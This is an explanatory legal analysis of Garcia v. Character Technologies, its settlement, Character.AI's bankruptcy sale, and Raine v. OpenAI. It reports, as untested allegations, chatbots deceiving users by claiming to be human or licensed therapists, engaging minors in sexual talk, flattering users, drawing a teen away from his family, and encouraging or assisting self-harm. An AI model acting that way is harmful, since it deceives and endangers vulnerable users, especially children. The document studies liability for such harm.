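# Garcia v. Character Technologies and the liability of AI developers for harm from chatbots

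## What the May 2025 order decided about who can be sued and for what

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is a wrongful-death suit that Megan Garcia of Orlando, Florida, filed in October 2024, eight months after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI app lets people chat with AI "characters" modelled on celebrities, fictional figures or the users' own inventions. She also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had employed both men before they started the company and rehired them in August 2024. Her lawyers, in Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, call it the first wrongful-death suit against an AI chatbot company. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all of the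 suit go forward. Her *Order* (2025) covers Character Technologies, its founders and Google, which allegedly supplied the company's technology.

Garcia alleges the following, which no court ever tested against evidence. Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, two weeks after he turned 14, when app stores still rated it suitable for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially one called Daenerys Targaryen, and some of the conversations were sexual. Within a couple of months he had grown withdrawn and quit a school basketball team. Later he began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but did not know about the app and suspected social media. On 23 February 2024 his parents took his phone away. He found it five days later and died by suicide that evening, moments after the chatbot had asked him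 to "come home".

Judge Conway did not test it either, because she was ruling on a motion to dismiss, which is a request to end a suit at the start because the facts alleged, taken as true, would not entitle the plaintiff to win. On such a motion, the judge hears no witnesses and decides from the complaint whether the claims are plausible, drawing every reasonable inference in the plaintiff's favour. She concluded, for example, that Garcia "sufficiently alleges" Google's liability, which leaves open whether Google did any of the things in the complaint.

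The order also binds no other court. Federal trial judges must follow the Supreme Court and the court of appeals above them, but not each other. The Supreme Court observed in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011) that a district judge's decision does not bind even the same judge in a different case, and the Seventh Circuit made the same point about judges within one district in *David Shelby v. M. Gelios, et al* (2010). Such a ruling has only persuasive authority, which means other courts may follow it if they find the reasoning good. Judge Conway was also applying Florida tort law, and judges elsewhere have their own states' law to apply. Her reasoning still mattered outside Florida because other families soon made similar claims. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over ChatGPT, asserted nearly identical causes of action, according to Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI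 Chatbots Could Backfire*.

### When an app is a product

Under strict product liability, a maker or seller is liable for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* quotes Roger Traynor, the California judge who did much to establish the doctrine, who wrote that manufacturers should bear these costs because injured people are "powerless to protect themselves". Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* describes three types of claim: manufacturing defects, design defects, and failure to warn users of a product's risks. Garcia pleaded the last two.

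All of this assumes a product, but Character Technologies argued that it sells a service. Florida's courts follow a standard legal treatise that gives examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but doesn't define the word. Judges elsewhere have long refused to extend it to ideas and expression, rejecting product claims over *Dungeons & Dragons* books and over a video game that had allegedly inspired a stabbing. Judges disagree about social media. In 2023, a California state judge ruled that Facebook is more like a service, while a federal judge in the state let families sue over particular functions of social media apps.

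Judge Conway held that Character.AI is a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character ...", but not so far as they arise from ideas or expressions within it. Her closest support came from two Florida cases. In one, a state trial judge had treated Lyft's driver app as a product after a crash that the plaintiff blamed on the app's distracting design. In the other, a magistrate judge had recommended the same for the dating app Grindr, but the parties ended the case before a district judge adopted the recommendation. This is weak authority, and another court could fairly say so. Practitioners have still given the ruling weight. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) presents it as extending the reasoning of the social media cases to generative AI.

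### Sorting the allegations

The distinction between design and expression has to be tested on real allegations. Judge Conway named six, classifying four as design choices and two as content. One rough check on her classification is whether a jury could find the fault without reading any of the chats.

| Allegation | Judge Conway's side of the line | Could a jury find the fault without reading the chats? |
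|---|---|---|
| The app does not confirm users' ages | Design | Yes |
| It has no tool for reporting harm | Design | Yes |
| Users cannot exclude indecent content | Design | Partly: the setting is a feature, but its job is to block content |
| Characters have human mannerisms | Design | Only for some of them |
| Characters talked about sex with Sewell | Expression | No |
| Characters made remarks about suicide | Expression | No |

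The top two rows are easy because neither depends on what a character writes. An age check operates before any conversation begins, and a reporting button works the same way in every conversation. The missing filter is a little harder. In the *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024), Garcia's lawyers, Matthew Bergman, Meetali Jain and their colleagues, described testing the app in August 2024 with an account whose user claimed to be 13. The company's own filter interrupted the chatbot eight times, but the sexual talk continued. A plaintiff can show that users had no filter switch without quoting any of this, but has to examine what the company's filter let through to show that it works badly.

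Human mannerisms are hard to classify as either interface or expression, because the phrase covers different things. The three dots that the app shows while the software prepares a reply, familiar from messaging with other people, are part of the interface and not anyone's expression in the ordinary sense. But the characters also stutter to convey nervousness, write "Uhm" and "Heh", and in many cases insist, when a user asks, that they are real people. These mannerisms reach the user only as words. In the original complaint, Garcia's lawyers proposed barring first-person pronouns, expressions of emotion, opinions that begin with "I think", and personal anecdotes. Such limits are hard to separate from expression because they would change both what a character like Daenerys says and who she is.

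There is still a good argument for calling all of these habits design. Garcia alleges that the company chose them in advance, for characters in general, to hold users' attention. A manufacturer chooses the shape of a part in much the same way. In her March 2025 brief, quoted in Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, Garcia put the fault in building a chatbot that the defendants knew, or should have known, would behave as it did. But this argument has no natural stopping point, because everything a language model writes, including the sexual talk and the remarks about suicide, results from how its developers built and trained it. If a foreseeable tendency to produce harmful text is a design defect, very little of what a chatbot writes would count as expression rather than design.

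Judge Conway came close to that position when she wrote that "these harmful interactions were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She did not explain how far this reasoning extends. On a narrow reading, Garcia could recover for what the chatbot wrote only if the lack of an age check or a similar feature had exposed Sewell to it. A broad reading would allow Garcia to use the chats themselves as proof that the model was defective.

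In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls the line "illusory." He argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that an app's design is part of its developer's expression. His argument is persuasive for a chatbot's mannerisms but much less so for a reporting button. Goldman adds that an app cannot be defective for lacking an age check if the Constitution forbids the government from requiring one. The Supreme Court weakened this point a month later, when it upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites.

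### Duty, warnings and the other claims

Garcia also sued for negligence, which required her to show that the defendants owed Sewell a duty of care. In Florida, a person ordinarily has no duty to prevent someone else's suicide unless they have taken custody or control of that person, as a hospital does with a confined patient. Garcia argued that the company's control over its app was enough, but Judge Conway found no authority for that argument.

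She found a duty on another basis, a 1992 Florida Supreme Court decision. Under that decision, anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others must take care to reduce it if they are in a position to control it. She wrote that the defendants had created such a risk by releasing the app to the public, and she relied on Garcia's many allegations that they knew of the dangers beforehand. Her reasoning is brief and isn't limited to role-play or children, so a plaintiff could use it against any chatbot developer that knew of a similar risk before launch.

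The failure-to-warn claim survived on the single allegation that Garcia would have kept her son off the app had she known its dangers. The defendants argued that she had to allege a habit of heeding warnings or restricting his use of technology, but Judge Conway knew of no case that required this. Garcia also claimed negligence per se, which treats the violation of a protective statute as proof of carelessness. She relied on a Florida law against simulating sexual acts live online for a viewer under 16. It is doubtful that a text conversation can do this, but Judge Conway let the claim proceed because neither side had offered more than conclusory statements on the point.

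The judge let Garcia's deceptive trade practices claim go forward. Garcia alleged that characters deceptively insisted they were human and claimed to be licensed therapists. She did not allege that Sewell believed the therapists were licensed, but she did allege that he believed Daenerys was real. The judge held that she had properly pleaded that the "anthropomorphic design decisions", meaning the choices that made the characters seem human, had harmed him. The judge also allowed a claim for unjust enrichment over Sewell's subscription fees and personal data.

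Judge Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, without leave to amend. Florida courts typically expect offensive physical contact before they find conduct outrageous enough to support this claim, and all of the conduct here took place online. Even if the conduct did qualify, it was directed at Sewell, and Garcia, his mother, was not present.

### Two routes to Google

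Google says it had no part in developing Character.AI's products, as Fortune (2025) reported. Garcia gives a different account, in which Shazeer and De Freitas worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. Google refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that November they left to found their company. In May 2023 Google began supplying the company with cloud computing in return for a loan convertible into shares. In August 2024 Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a licence to the company's model and brought the founders back.

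Garcia's first theory was that Google is liable as a component part manufacturer, a firm that supplies part of a finished product. In Florida, a plaintiff can establish this liability by showing that the part itself was defective and caused the harm. She can also establish it by showing that the supplier substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, that the integration made the product defective, and that the defect caused the harm.

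Judge Conway reasoned that if Garcia meant only that Character Technologies had used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public, then Google had not supplied a part of the app. But Garcia also alleged that the underlying model "was invented and initially built at Google" and that Google contributed intellectual property to the app. To show that Google took part in building the model into the app, she alleged that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised chips. The judge contrasted this with a case in which another Florida court had found that a firm did not participate enough by designing car seats together with the carmaker Saturn. Her reasoning here is open to criticism, because supplying the computers on which a model runs is different from helping to build that model into an app.

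The link between Google's alleged component and Sewell's death depends on treating the model's human-like character as a defect. A later judge who classified human mannerisms as expression instead would remove that link.

Goldman warns that, under the component theory, any company that lets others build on its language model could be strictly liable for whatever they make. The order gives him some support, because a supplier of a defective component can be liable without helping to build the final product. But Judge Conway did not go that far. She relied on the model's origins inside Google and on Google's considerable involvement afterwards. A developer that only sells access to a standard model could argue that its case differs on both points.

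The other route to holding Google liable was aiding and abetting, which required Garcia to allege that Character Technologies had committed a wrong, that Google actually knew of it, and that Google substantially assisted it. Carelessness or recklessness in failing to notice the wrong does not count as actual knowledge. Judge Conway inferred knowledge from Google's internal safety research. Google employees had warned that people might "ascribe too much meaning to the text" language models produce, and Garcia alleged that internal reports had revealed LaMDA's defects. The judge compared this with a case in which a bank's own fraud investigator had examined a swindler's accounts.

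*Twitter v. Taamneh* was an obstacle to Garcia's claim that Google had assisted Character Technologies. In that 2023 case, the Supreme Court ruled that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack by running services open to everybody. Judge Conway distinguished it because Google's cloud services, as Garcia described them, were available only to sophisticated customers and "catered to fit" Character Technologies' needs.

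Knowledge looks like the weaker of the two elements, because what Google's researchers understood about LaMDA in 2021 is not the same as what Google knew about another company's app in 2023. Goldman notes that the judge could not consider any fixes that either company had made in between. Garcia's lawyers may also have seen this weakness, because the amended complaint they filed on 1 July 2025 gave more detail on this claim, according to MLex's *Florida parents file amended US complaint against Character Technologies, Google* (2025).

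### Why the founders stayed in

Shazeer and De Freitas argued that a Florida court had no power over them personally. Garcia conceded that the usual grounds for such power were missing. She relied instead on the alter-ego exception, under which a court can treat a company and its owners as one. She would have to show that the founders dominated the company so completely that it had no separate existence, used it for a fraudulent or improper purpose, and injured her by doing so.

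Garcia's complaint never mentions an alter ego, but it alleges that the founders controlled the company, wrote much of the model's code, and set the firm up to get around Google's safety rules before leaving "a shell of a company" behind. Judge Conway thought these allegations "conceivably could support" an alter ego theory. The founders had filed no sworn evidence against it because, they said, they had not realised Garcia was making that argument. The judge therefore denied their motion for the time being, gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on the point, and let the founders refile afterwards.

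### Speech

All the defendants argued that the First Amendment bars the whole suit. They relied mainly on the right of the app's users to receive speech. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* (Calvert, 2025) pointed out before the ruling that this approach lets a court avoid deciding who or what is speaking. Judge Conway agreed that the company may assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer vendor assert the rights of young men whom Oklahoma had barred from buying beer.

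The judge wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage". She found that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech", because they compared the chatbot to video games and social media without explaining how they were alike. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves its decisions to a language model. Free-speech advocates objected at once, and FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the analysis "cursory". Because the judge left the question open, a later ruling for the defendants could still have cut back the claims that depend on what the characters wrote.

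### How the two sides read it

Garcia's lawyers claimed more than the order decided. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), published the day the court filed the order, they announced that the outputs "are not protected speech" because no human intention lies behind them. Judge Conway had not decided that, and she had agreed with the defendants that Garcia's proposed intent requirement comes from a test for conduct, not for words. The lawyers also announced that the language model is a product, but the judge had written about defects in the app. They said the founders were subject to the court's jurisdiction, a question she had left for later. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* goes further and says she "pierced the corporate veil". The lawyers did describe the ruling on Google accurately when they wrote that they had "sufficiently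 alleged" its help and its knowledge.

Goldman thought the ruling was just as sweeping, but he deplored it. He called it "extremely dangerous" for the AI industry and predicted that it would bring more suits. He also doubted that it would last, and suggested that early wins of this kind may give plaintiffs false hope. He repeatedly pointed to summary judgment, when a judge reviews the evidence both sides have gathered and decides whether anything remains for a jury. At that stage, Google could have shown what its cloud contract involved, and Garcia would have needed proof of where the model came from. His caution fits the order better than his alarm or the lawyers' celebration, because nearly every holding depends on an allegation that the defendants had not yet had a chance to rebut. The parties settled in January 2026, so the defendants never had to rebut those allegations.

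## The refused appeal, the settlement and Character.AI's bankruptcy

### The request for an early appeal

By late June 2025, Character Technologies and Google had each asked Judge Conway to let them appeal before the case went any further, which is known as an interlocutory appeal. A defendant who loses a motion to dismiss in federal court has no automatic right to one. In an unrelated 2025 case, the US District Court for the District of Arizona described such appeals as a limited exception to the rule that only final orders can be appealed.

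The exception comes from 28 U.S.C. § 1292(b), which sets three conditions. The order must involve a controlling question of law, there must be substantial ground for disagreement about that question, and an immediate appeal must have a real prospect of ending the litigation sooner. The trial judge has to certify that her order meets all three, and even then the court of appeals can decline to hear the appeal.

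Character Technologies wanted the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, to decide whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. Google wanted the court to review the ruling on aiding and abetting. Both asked Judge Conway to pause the case in the meantime.

### What the outside groups argued

In a brief supporting Character Technologies, the free-speech nonprofit FIRE (2025) argued that whether a language model's words are speech is a pure question of law, which an appeals court could answer without studying any evidence. The defendants might win outright if the court ruled that the words are speech, and even the opposite ruling would narrow the case.

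FIRE also feared that other courts would follow the first ruling on a new technology by default. Its example was *Zeran v. America Online*, a 1997 case in which an appeals court interpreted Section 230, the federal law protecting websites from liability for their users' posts, as a broad immunity. Hundreds of courts adopted that interpretation. The comparison is a little strained, because Judge Conway's order, unlike an appeals court's ruling, bound no other judge.

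On the speech question, FIRE argued that the judge had overlooked how people shape a chatbot's output. Developers choose the training material and tune the model towards the replies they want, and users steer it with their prompts. FIRE thought she would surely have protected a choose-your-own-adventure story based on *Game of Thrones*, or a conversation with an actor impersonating one of its characters. It objected to her reliance on Justice Barrett, who had written only for herself and said only that the constitutional position "might" be different. It also pointed to people who were suing AI companies for defamation, since a chatbot's words can defame someone only if they are speech.

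These are good arguments against a ruling that chatbot output is not speech. But Judge Conway had left that question open, so an appeals court would have had less to reverse than FIRE's brief implied.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), two digital-rights nonprofits, took no side on who should win. Their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) describes the human choices involved in making a chatbot, from selecting training data to grading draft answers and writing the instructions that set its tone. It starts with ELIZA, an early chatbot by Joseph Weizenbaum. When a user mentioned "my mother," ELIZA asked about other relatives, but when a user mentioned "my father," it asked about him. Weizenbaum wrote those rules without knowing everything ELIZA would say, and CDT and EFF argued that speech rights have never required perfect control over the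 final message.

Their other argument is that users have a right to receive what a chatbot says, even if no human author can be found for each sentence. Justice William Brennan reasoned in a 1965 case about foreign propaganda in the mail that Americans have a right to receive information even when the sender has no right to send it. CDT and EFF warned that even a temporary refusal to decide the point could encourage legislators to dictate what chatbots say about evolution or same-sex weddings.

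They also conceded that protecting chatbot output as speech would not mean that "the use of chatbots may never give rise to liability". This weakened the case for an early appeal, because winning on the speech question would not necessarily have ended Garcia's suit.

Two technology trade associations, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), supported Google. They argued that under *Twitter v. Taamneh* a company is liable for helping with a wrong only if it took part "consciously and culpably". They said that what Judge Conway saw as tailoring in Google's cloud services was only Character Technologies choosing and configuring publicly available tools, as any business customer does. They also said that Microsoft Azure, Cloudflare, Stripe and others could face similar suits.

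The trade associations had a point about tailoring, because configuring a cloud service is ordinary. But they overstated the danger when they said providers could face suits "based solely on how a third party uses their tools", because Judge Conway had also relied on Google's safety research as a sign of what the company knew. Stripe has no comparable history with the businesses whose payments it processes.

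### Why the judge refused

Judge Conway did not consider any of these briefs. Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025) reported that, in a short docket entry, she denied four requests to file them, calling such briefs unhelpful to her decision. Mealey's *Family* (2025) reported that Garcia's family opposed the appeal, arguing that the speech questions might be "controversial, important, or potentially influential for courts" but that answering them early would do little to advance the case.

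In July, the judge refused to certify her ruling for immediate appeal because the case would go forward even if the appeals court reversed her, and because that court could not review the ruling without analysing Garcia's factual allegations (MLex, *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case*, 2025).

Her first reason follows from how she had divided the claims in May. Garcia could argue that the app was defective because it had no age check, whether or not the First Amendment protected the characters' words. Google could have won on aiding and abetting and still faced the claim that it supplied a component. The defendants answered that the First Amendment barred every claim, but they would have had to persuade the Eleventh Circuit of this much broader argument to end the case.

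The second reason fits Google's request better than Character Technologies'. Deciding whether Google gave substantial help requires looking at what Garcia alleged about Google's services. The question of whether a language model's output can ever be speech is more abstract, and FIRE was probably right that an appeals court could have answered it in isolation. But that answer alone would not have determined whether Garcia could recover for these particular conversations.

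### The founders try again

After the refusal, the parties returned to the question Judge Conway had postponed in May, whether a Florida court had jurisdiction over Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. In August 2025 both men renewed their motions to dismiss, arguing that they had no connection to Florida and that the court had no reason to disregard the company's separate existence (Mealey's, *Individual Defendants Push Jurisdiction Flaws In AI Product Liability Suit*, 2025).

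In December Garcia repeated her alter-ego argument against one of the founders, and a month later the parties settled. The chronology in Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* lists no ruling on the argument, so the parties seem to have settled before the court decided it.

### The settlement and the other families

On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had reached a "mediated settlement in principle", according to the filing quoted by Dawn. The settlement covered Character Technologies, both founders and Google. Duffy reported for CNN that the defendants had also settled four other cases in Texas, Colorado and New York.

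None of the allegations in those cases reached a trial either:

- **Texas.** Two parents sued in December 2024 on behalf of their children. The suit alleged that a chatbot had encouraged a 17-year-old to self-harm and had suggested that murdering one's parents was a reasonable response to limits on screen time.
- **Colorado.** Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta sued in September 2025 over the death of their 13-year-old. Theirs is one of the suits that, as Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, puts it, blame the defendants for minors' suicides. Another Colorado family also settled.
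- **New York.** This suit named the same defendants. State attorneys general later summarised the private suits as a group, saying they alleged that the chatbots had manipulated and isolated children and exposed them to sexual content and violence.

The Colorado suit was part of a new round of lawsuits. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) reported three new complaints in two days that September. One accused the app's programmers of designing it "in a manner that would abuse and molest children".

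The parties did not disclose the terms, so it is impossible to tell how much the families received or how much of it came from Google. Google's share would have given later plaintiffs a rough sign of how seriously the company took the claims against it. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, found no admission of liability in the filings.

A fee dispute among lawyers is one of the few public signs that the settlement involved a payment. In February 2026 an Orlando law firm asked the court for a contingency fee, a share of what a client recovers, and complained that it had been, in Law360's words, "left in the dark" about the settlement. A former attorney called the firm's claims "baseless", and the judge ordered the firm to produce documents to support them.

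The settlement took most of the year to complete. Judge Conway dismissed the case in January but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. Courts generally have to approve settlements for children, and MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026) reported that at the end of July the Colorado parties were still waiting for approval.

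*ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court dockets on an app maker's website, gives the fullest account of the last steps. The New York plaintiff described her agreement as part of a "global settlement" with "numerous claimants", which suggests that it also covered people who had not sued publicly. A California probate court approved the global settlement in July, and a referee approved the individual agreements on 11 October. On 15 October, Garcia's side dismissed the suit with prejudice, which means they cannot bring the same claims again. The Texas suit ended the same way on 21 October.

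Between the referee's approval and Garcia's dismissal, Character Technologies went bankrupt.

### Bankruptcy and sale

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under a court's supervision while it reorganises or, as here, sells itself. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put the company's debts at more than $50 million. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reported that the chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds".

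Character.AI would have struggled financially even without the lawsuits, although the prospect of more suits can't have helped it raise money. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures that the news site 404 Media took from Adams's sworn declaration. In 2025 the company spent $10 million a month on computing, while its total monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, even after it had cut staff and switched to cheaper models that other developers had released.

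Character.AI's most sensitive asset was the text of its users' chats and audio calls, including what they had disclosed about their mental health. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, a coalition of state attorneys general warned the court about these records in a notice that Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) quotes at length. The attorneys general argued that removing names would not make the records anonymous, because people mention their jobs, homes and whereabouts. They wanted all users to have a chance to delete their data before any sale, and limits on using the chats to train models.

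The notice reserved the states' right to object later. In early November the company's standard sale contract still contained none of the states' nine conditions, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). The law may not help the states much. Bankruptcy courts can appoint an ombudsman to protect consumers' privacy, but Bot Mutiny pointed out that this safeguard applies when a company has promised not to transfer its users' data, and Character.AI's policy made no such promise.

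On 2 December, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the app, the brand and the AI models at auction with a bid worth more than $32 million. The bid included $24.7 million in cash, and the deal covers 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Little is publicly known about the buyer, which Dent (2026) calls a "mystery company" in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. Disney, which had earlier demanded that the company stop using its characters, won a permanent licence to some of the intellectual property and certain of the company's legal claims for $20 million. The court scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December, and The News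 International reported opposition from state regulators ahead of it.

Character Technologies denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said that chat histories would move with the app so that adult users could keep their accounts, and that no accounts or data of anyone under 18 would move. This meets some of the states' concerns. But the attorneys general had argued that the company checked ages so poorly between 2022 and 2025 that it probably recorded many children as adults. If they are right, some children's conversations will still go to the buyer.

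### Claims against an insolvent developer

A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most private lawsuits against the company. People with claims file them in the bankruptcy court instead and wait for a share of the proceeds from the company's assets. Secured lenders are paid first from their collateral, and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid before ordinary debts. People with injury claims are usually ordinary unsecured creditors, who split the remainder in proportion to what the company owes them. They can recover more if the company had liability insurance.

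The two winning bids total about $52 million, against debts of more than $50 million and months of further losses. A family that had not settled by October 2026 therefore has little reason to expect full payment from Character Technologies, even with a strong case. It probably can't seek payment from the app's new owner for past harm either. In the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows, so that a buyer does not inherit its liabilities.

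The families who settled had luckier timing than those who didn't, but how much luckier depends on terms that nobody outside the deal has seen. If Character Technologies still owed them money on 12 October, they became creditors like everyone else it owed. Garcia seems unlikely to have permanently given up her claims three days later without payment, or a promise from someone who could still pay.

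Google could still pay damages, and the halt on lawsuits ordinarily protects only the bankrupt company, so a plaintiff can still pursue its partners. The two theories that Judge Conway allowed against Google, component supply and aiding and abetting, therefore have a practical importance that they lacked while Character Technologies could pay its own debts. They also matter more because of how the 2024 deal was structured. If Google had merged with the company, it would normally have taken on its liabilities. Instead it took a licence and rehired the founders, and the liabilities stayed with a business whose app sold two years later for about $32 million. The bankruptcy also makes it more important whether the founders can be sued in Florida, which is still undecided.

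Google's solvency does not guarantee that families can collect their full awards. In Florida, juries in negligence and product liability cases generally divide fault by percentage, and each defendant pays only its own share. If a jury assigned 80 per cent of the fault to Character Technologies and 20 per cent to Google, a family could collect Google's share and still lose most of its award. Plaintiffs would do better in states that let them recover the full amount from any one wrongdoer.

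## Raine v. OpenAI and the later suits by families and states

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025, three months after Judge Conway's order. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16. The suit was the first of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

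Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* gives the parents' account, which no court has tested. Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with geometry, chemistry and Spanish. By late autumn he was telling it about his loneliness and anxiety. The Raines allege that ChatGPT drew him away from his family, gave him information about suicide methods and offered to draft a note to his parents.

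The Raines bring seven claims. Four allege defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict product liability and negligence. The fifth says OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which bars unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, by encouraging a suicide and practising psychotherapy without a licence. The last two are a wrongful-death claim for the parents' own loss and a survival action, which lets them bring the claims Adam could have brought had he lived. The defendants are three OpenAI companies, the chief executive Sam Altman, and unnamed employees and investors who allegedly pushed for an early release.

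### The design choices under attack

The Raines say the defective product was GPT-4o, the model Adam used. They object to its memory for personal details, its human-sounding empathy and its sycophancy, or habit of agreeing with users. Much of this resembles Garcia's complaint about human mannerisms and is just as hard to separate from the chatbot's words.

The Raines' more distinctive allegation is about OpenAI's written rules for the model. Guidelines from 2022 instructed ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content with a reply such as "I can't answer that". In May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec. The new document instructed ChatGPT to give users space "to feel heard and understood" when discussing mental health, and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content to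 a section on taking extra care in risky situations. The Raines point out that ChatGPT still refused requests for copyrighted material outright.

The Raines read these documents more harshly than the quoted passages justify. The 2022 rule covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which need not include every conversation about suicidal feelings. The 2024 rule also told ChatGPT to encourage people to seek support and to provide crisis resources. A jury could conclude that OpenAI was trying not to turn away people in distress. Still, the rules give the Raines evidence from outside the chats that OpenAI made a deliberate choice, and Garcia's complaint had little comparable evidence. OpenAI could reply that rules about what a chatbot should write are editorial policy, and therefore also expression.

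The allegations about detection are harder to answer that way. According to the Raines, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, yet OpenAI did not end the conversations or alert his parents. They also cite figures OpenAI published with a later model. GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on requests for self-harm instructions in what appear to have been single-question tests, but 73.5 per cent in longer conversations. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can be "less reliable in long interactions".

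### Why the Raines call ChatGPT defective

The complaint offers little argument that ChatGPT is a product. It asserts that OpenAI sold "a mass-market product and/or product-like software" and that California's strict liability law applies. It focuses mainly on whether ChatGPT is defective, which plaintiffs in California can prove in either of two ways.

Under one test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Raines argue that nobody expects a chatbot to become a child's confidant and then help him harm himself, or expects its safety features to weaken during normal use. Under the other test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. California law favors plaintiffs on this test because once they show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must justify the design. The Raines' proposed safer design is OpenAI's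 earlier one, in which ChatGPT refused outright to discuss suicide. OpenAI could answer that such refusals would also harm some users by cutting them off when they ask for help.

Causation may be harder for the Raines to prove. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, who wrote that developers don't know precisely why a generative model produces certain words rather than others. The Raines therefore need evidence that the older rule would have changed what GPT-4o wrote to Adam. They point out that his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, after the February change, but his worsening distress could also explain the increase.

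### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. It said the chat history showed ChatGPT directing Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). Booth (2025), in *USA*, reported that OpenAI denied the chatbot had caused his death. In the filing, the company blamed his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. It also relied on its terms of use.

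Misuse generally defeats a product claim in California only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. A user's foreseeable carelessness can reduce the damages but doesn't end the case. OpenAI will struggle to call these conversations unforeseeable, because it wrote rules for them. The 100 referrals are better evidence for the company, since they suggest that the safeguards often worked and that Adam knew where to find help. They also help the Raines, who can ask why the system kept the conversation going after detecting the danger so many times.

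The defendants in *Garcia* asked the judge to dismiss the case, which led to a ruling on whether the claims were legally sufficient. OpenAI's answer in *Raine* led to no such ruling, because an answer disputes the allegations and lists defences but doesn't ask the judge to dismiss the case.

### How the case differs from *Garcia*

ChatGPT is a general assistant, and Adam began using it for homework, so a misuse defence fits it better than it would fit an app built around emotional role-play. OpenAI can also point to more benefits to weigh against the risks. But it can't easily compare ChatGPT to a novel or a video game, as Character Technologies did with its characters. The closest comparison is probably a reference book. In 1991 the federal appeals court for California refused to hold a publisher strictly liable for errors in a mushroom guide, reasoning that ideas are not products. However,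 the court suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product, so both sides can cite the decision.

The Raines rely on California law, while Judge Conway applied Florida's, so the split among California judges over social media apps is more relevant to their case than her order is. Because Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, lives in California, the Raines can also sue him there without the alter-ego theory that Garcia used to keep Character.AI's founders in a Florida court.

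Because the Raines sued in state court, their case could produce a stronger precedent than Garcia. If California's Court of Appeal publishes a decision on whether ChatGPT is a product, every trial court in the state must follow it. Judge Conway's order does not bind other courts, even in Florida.

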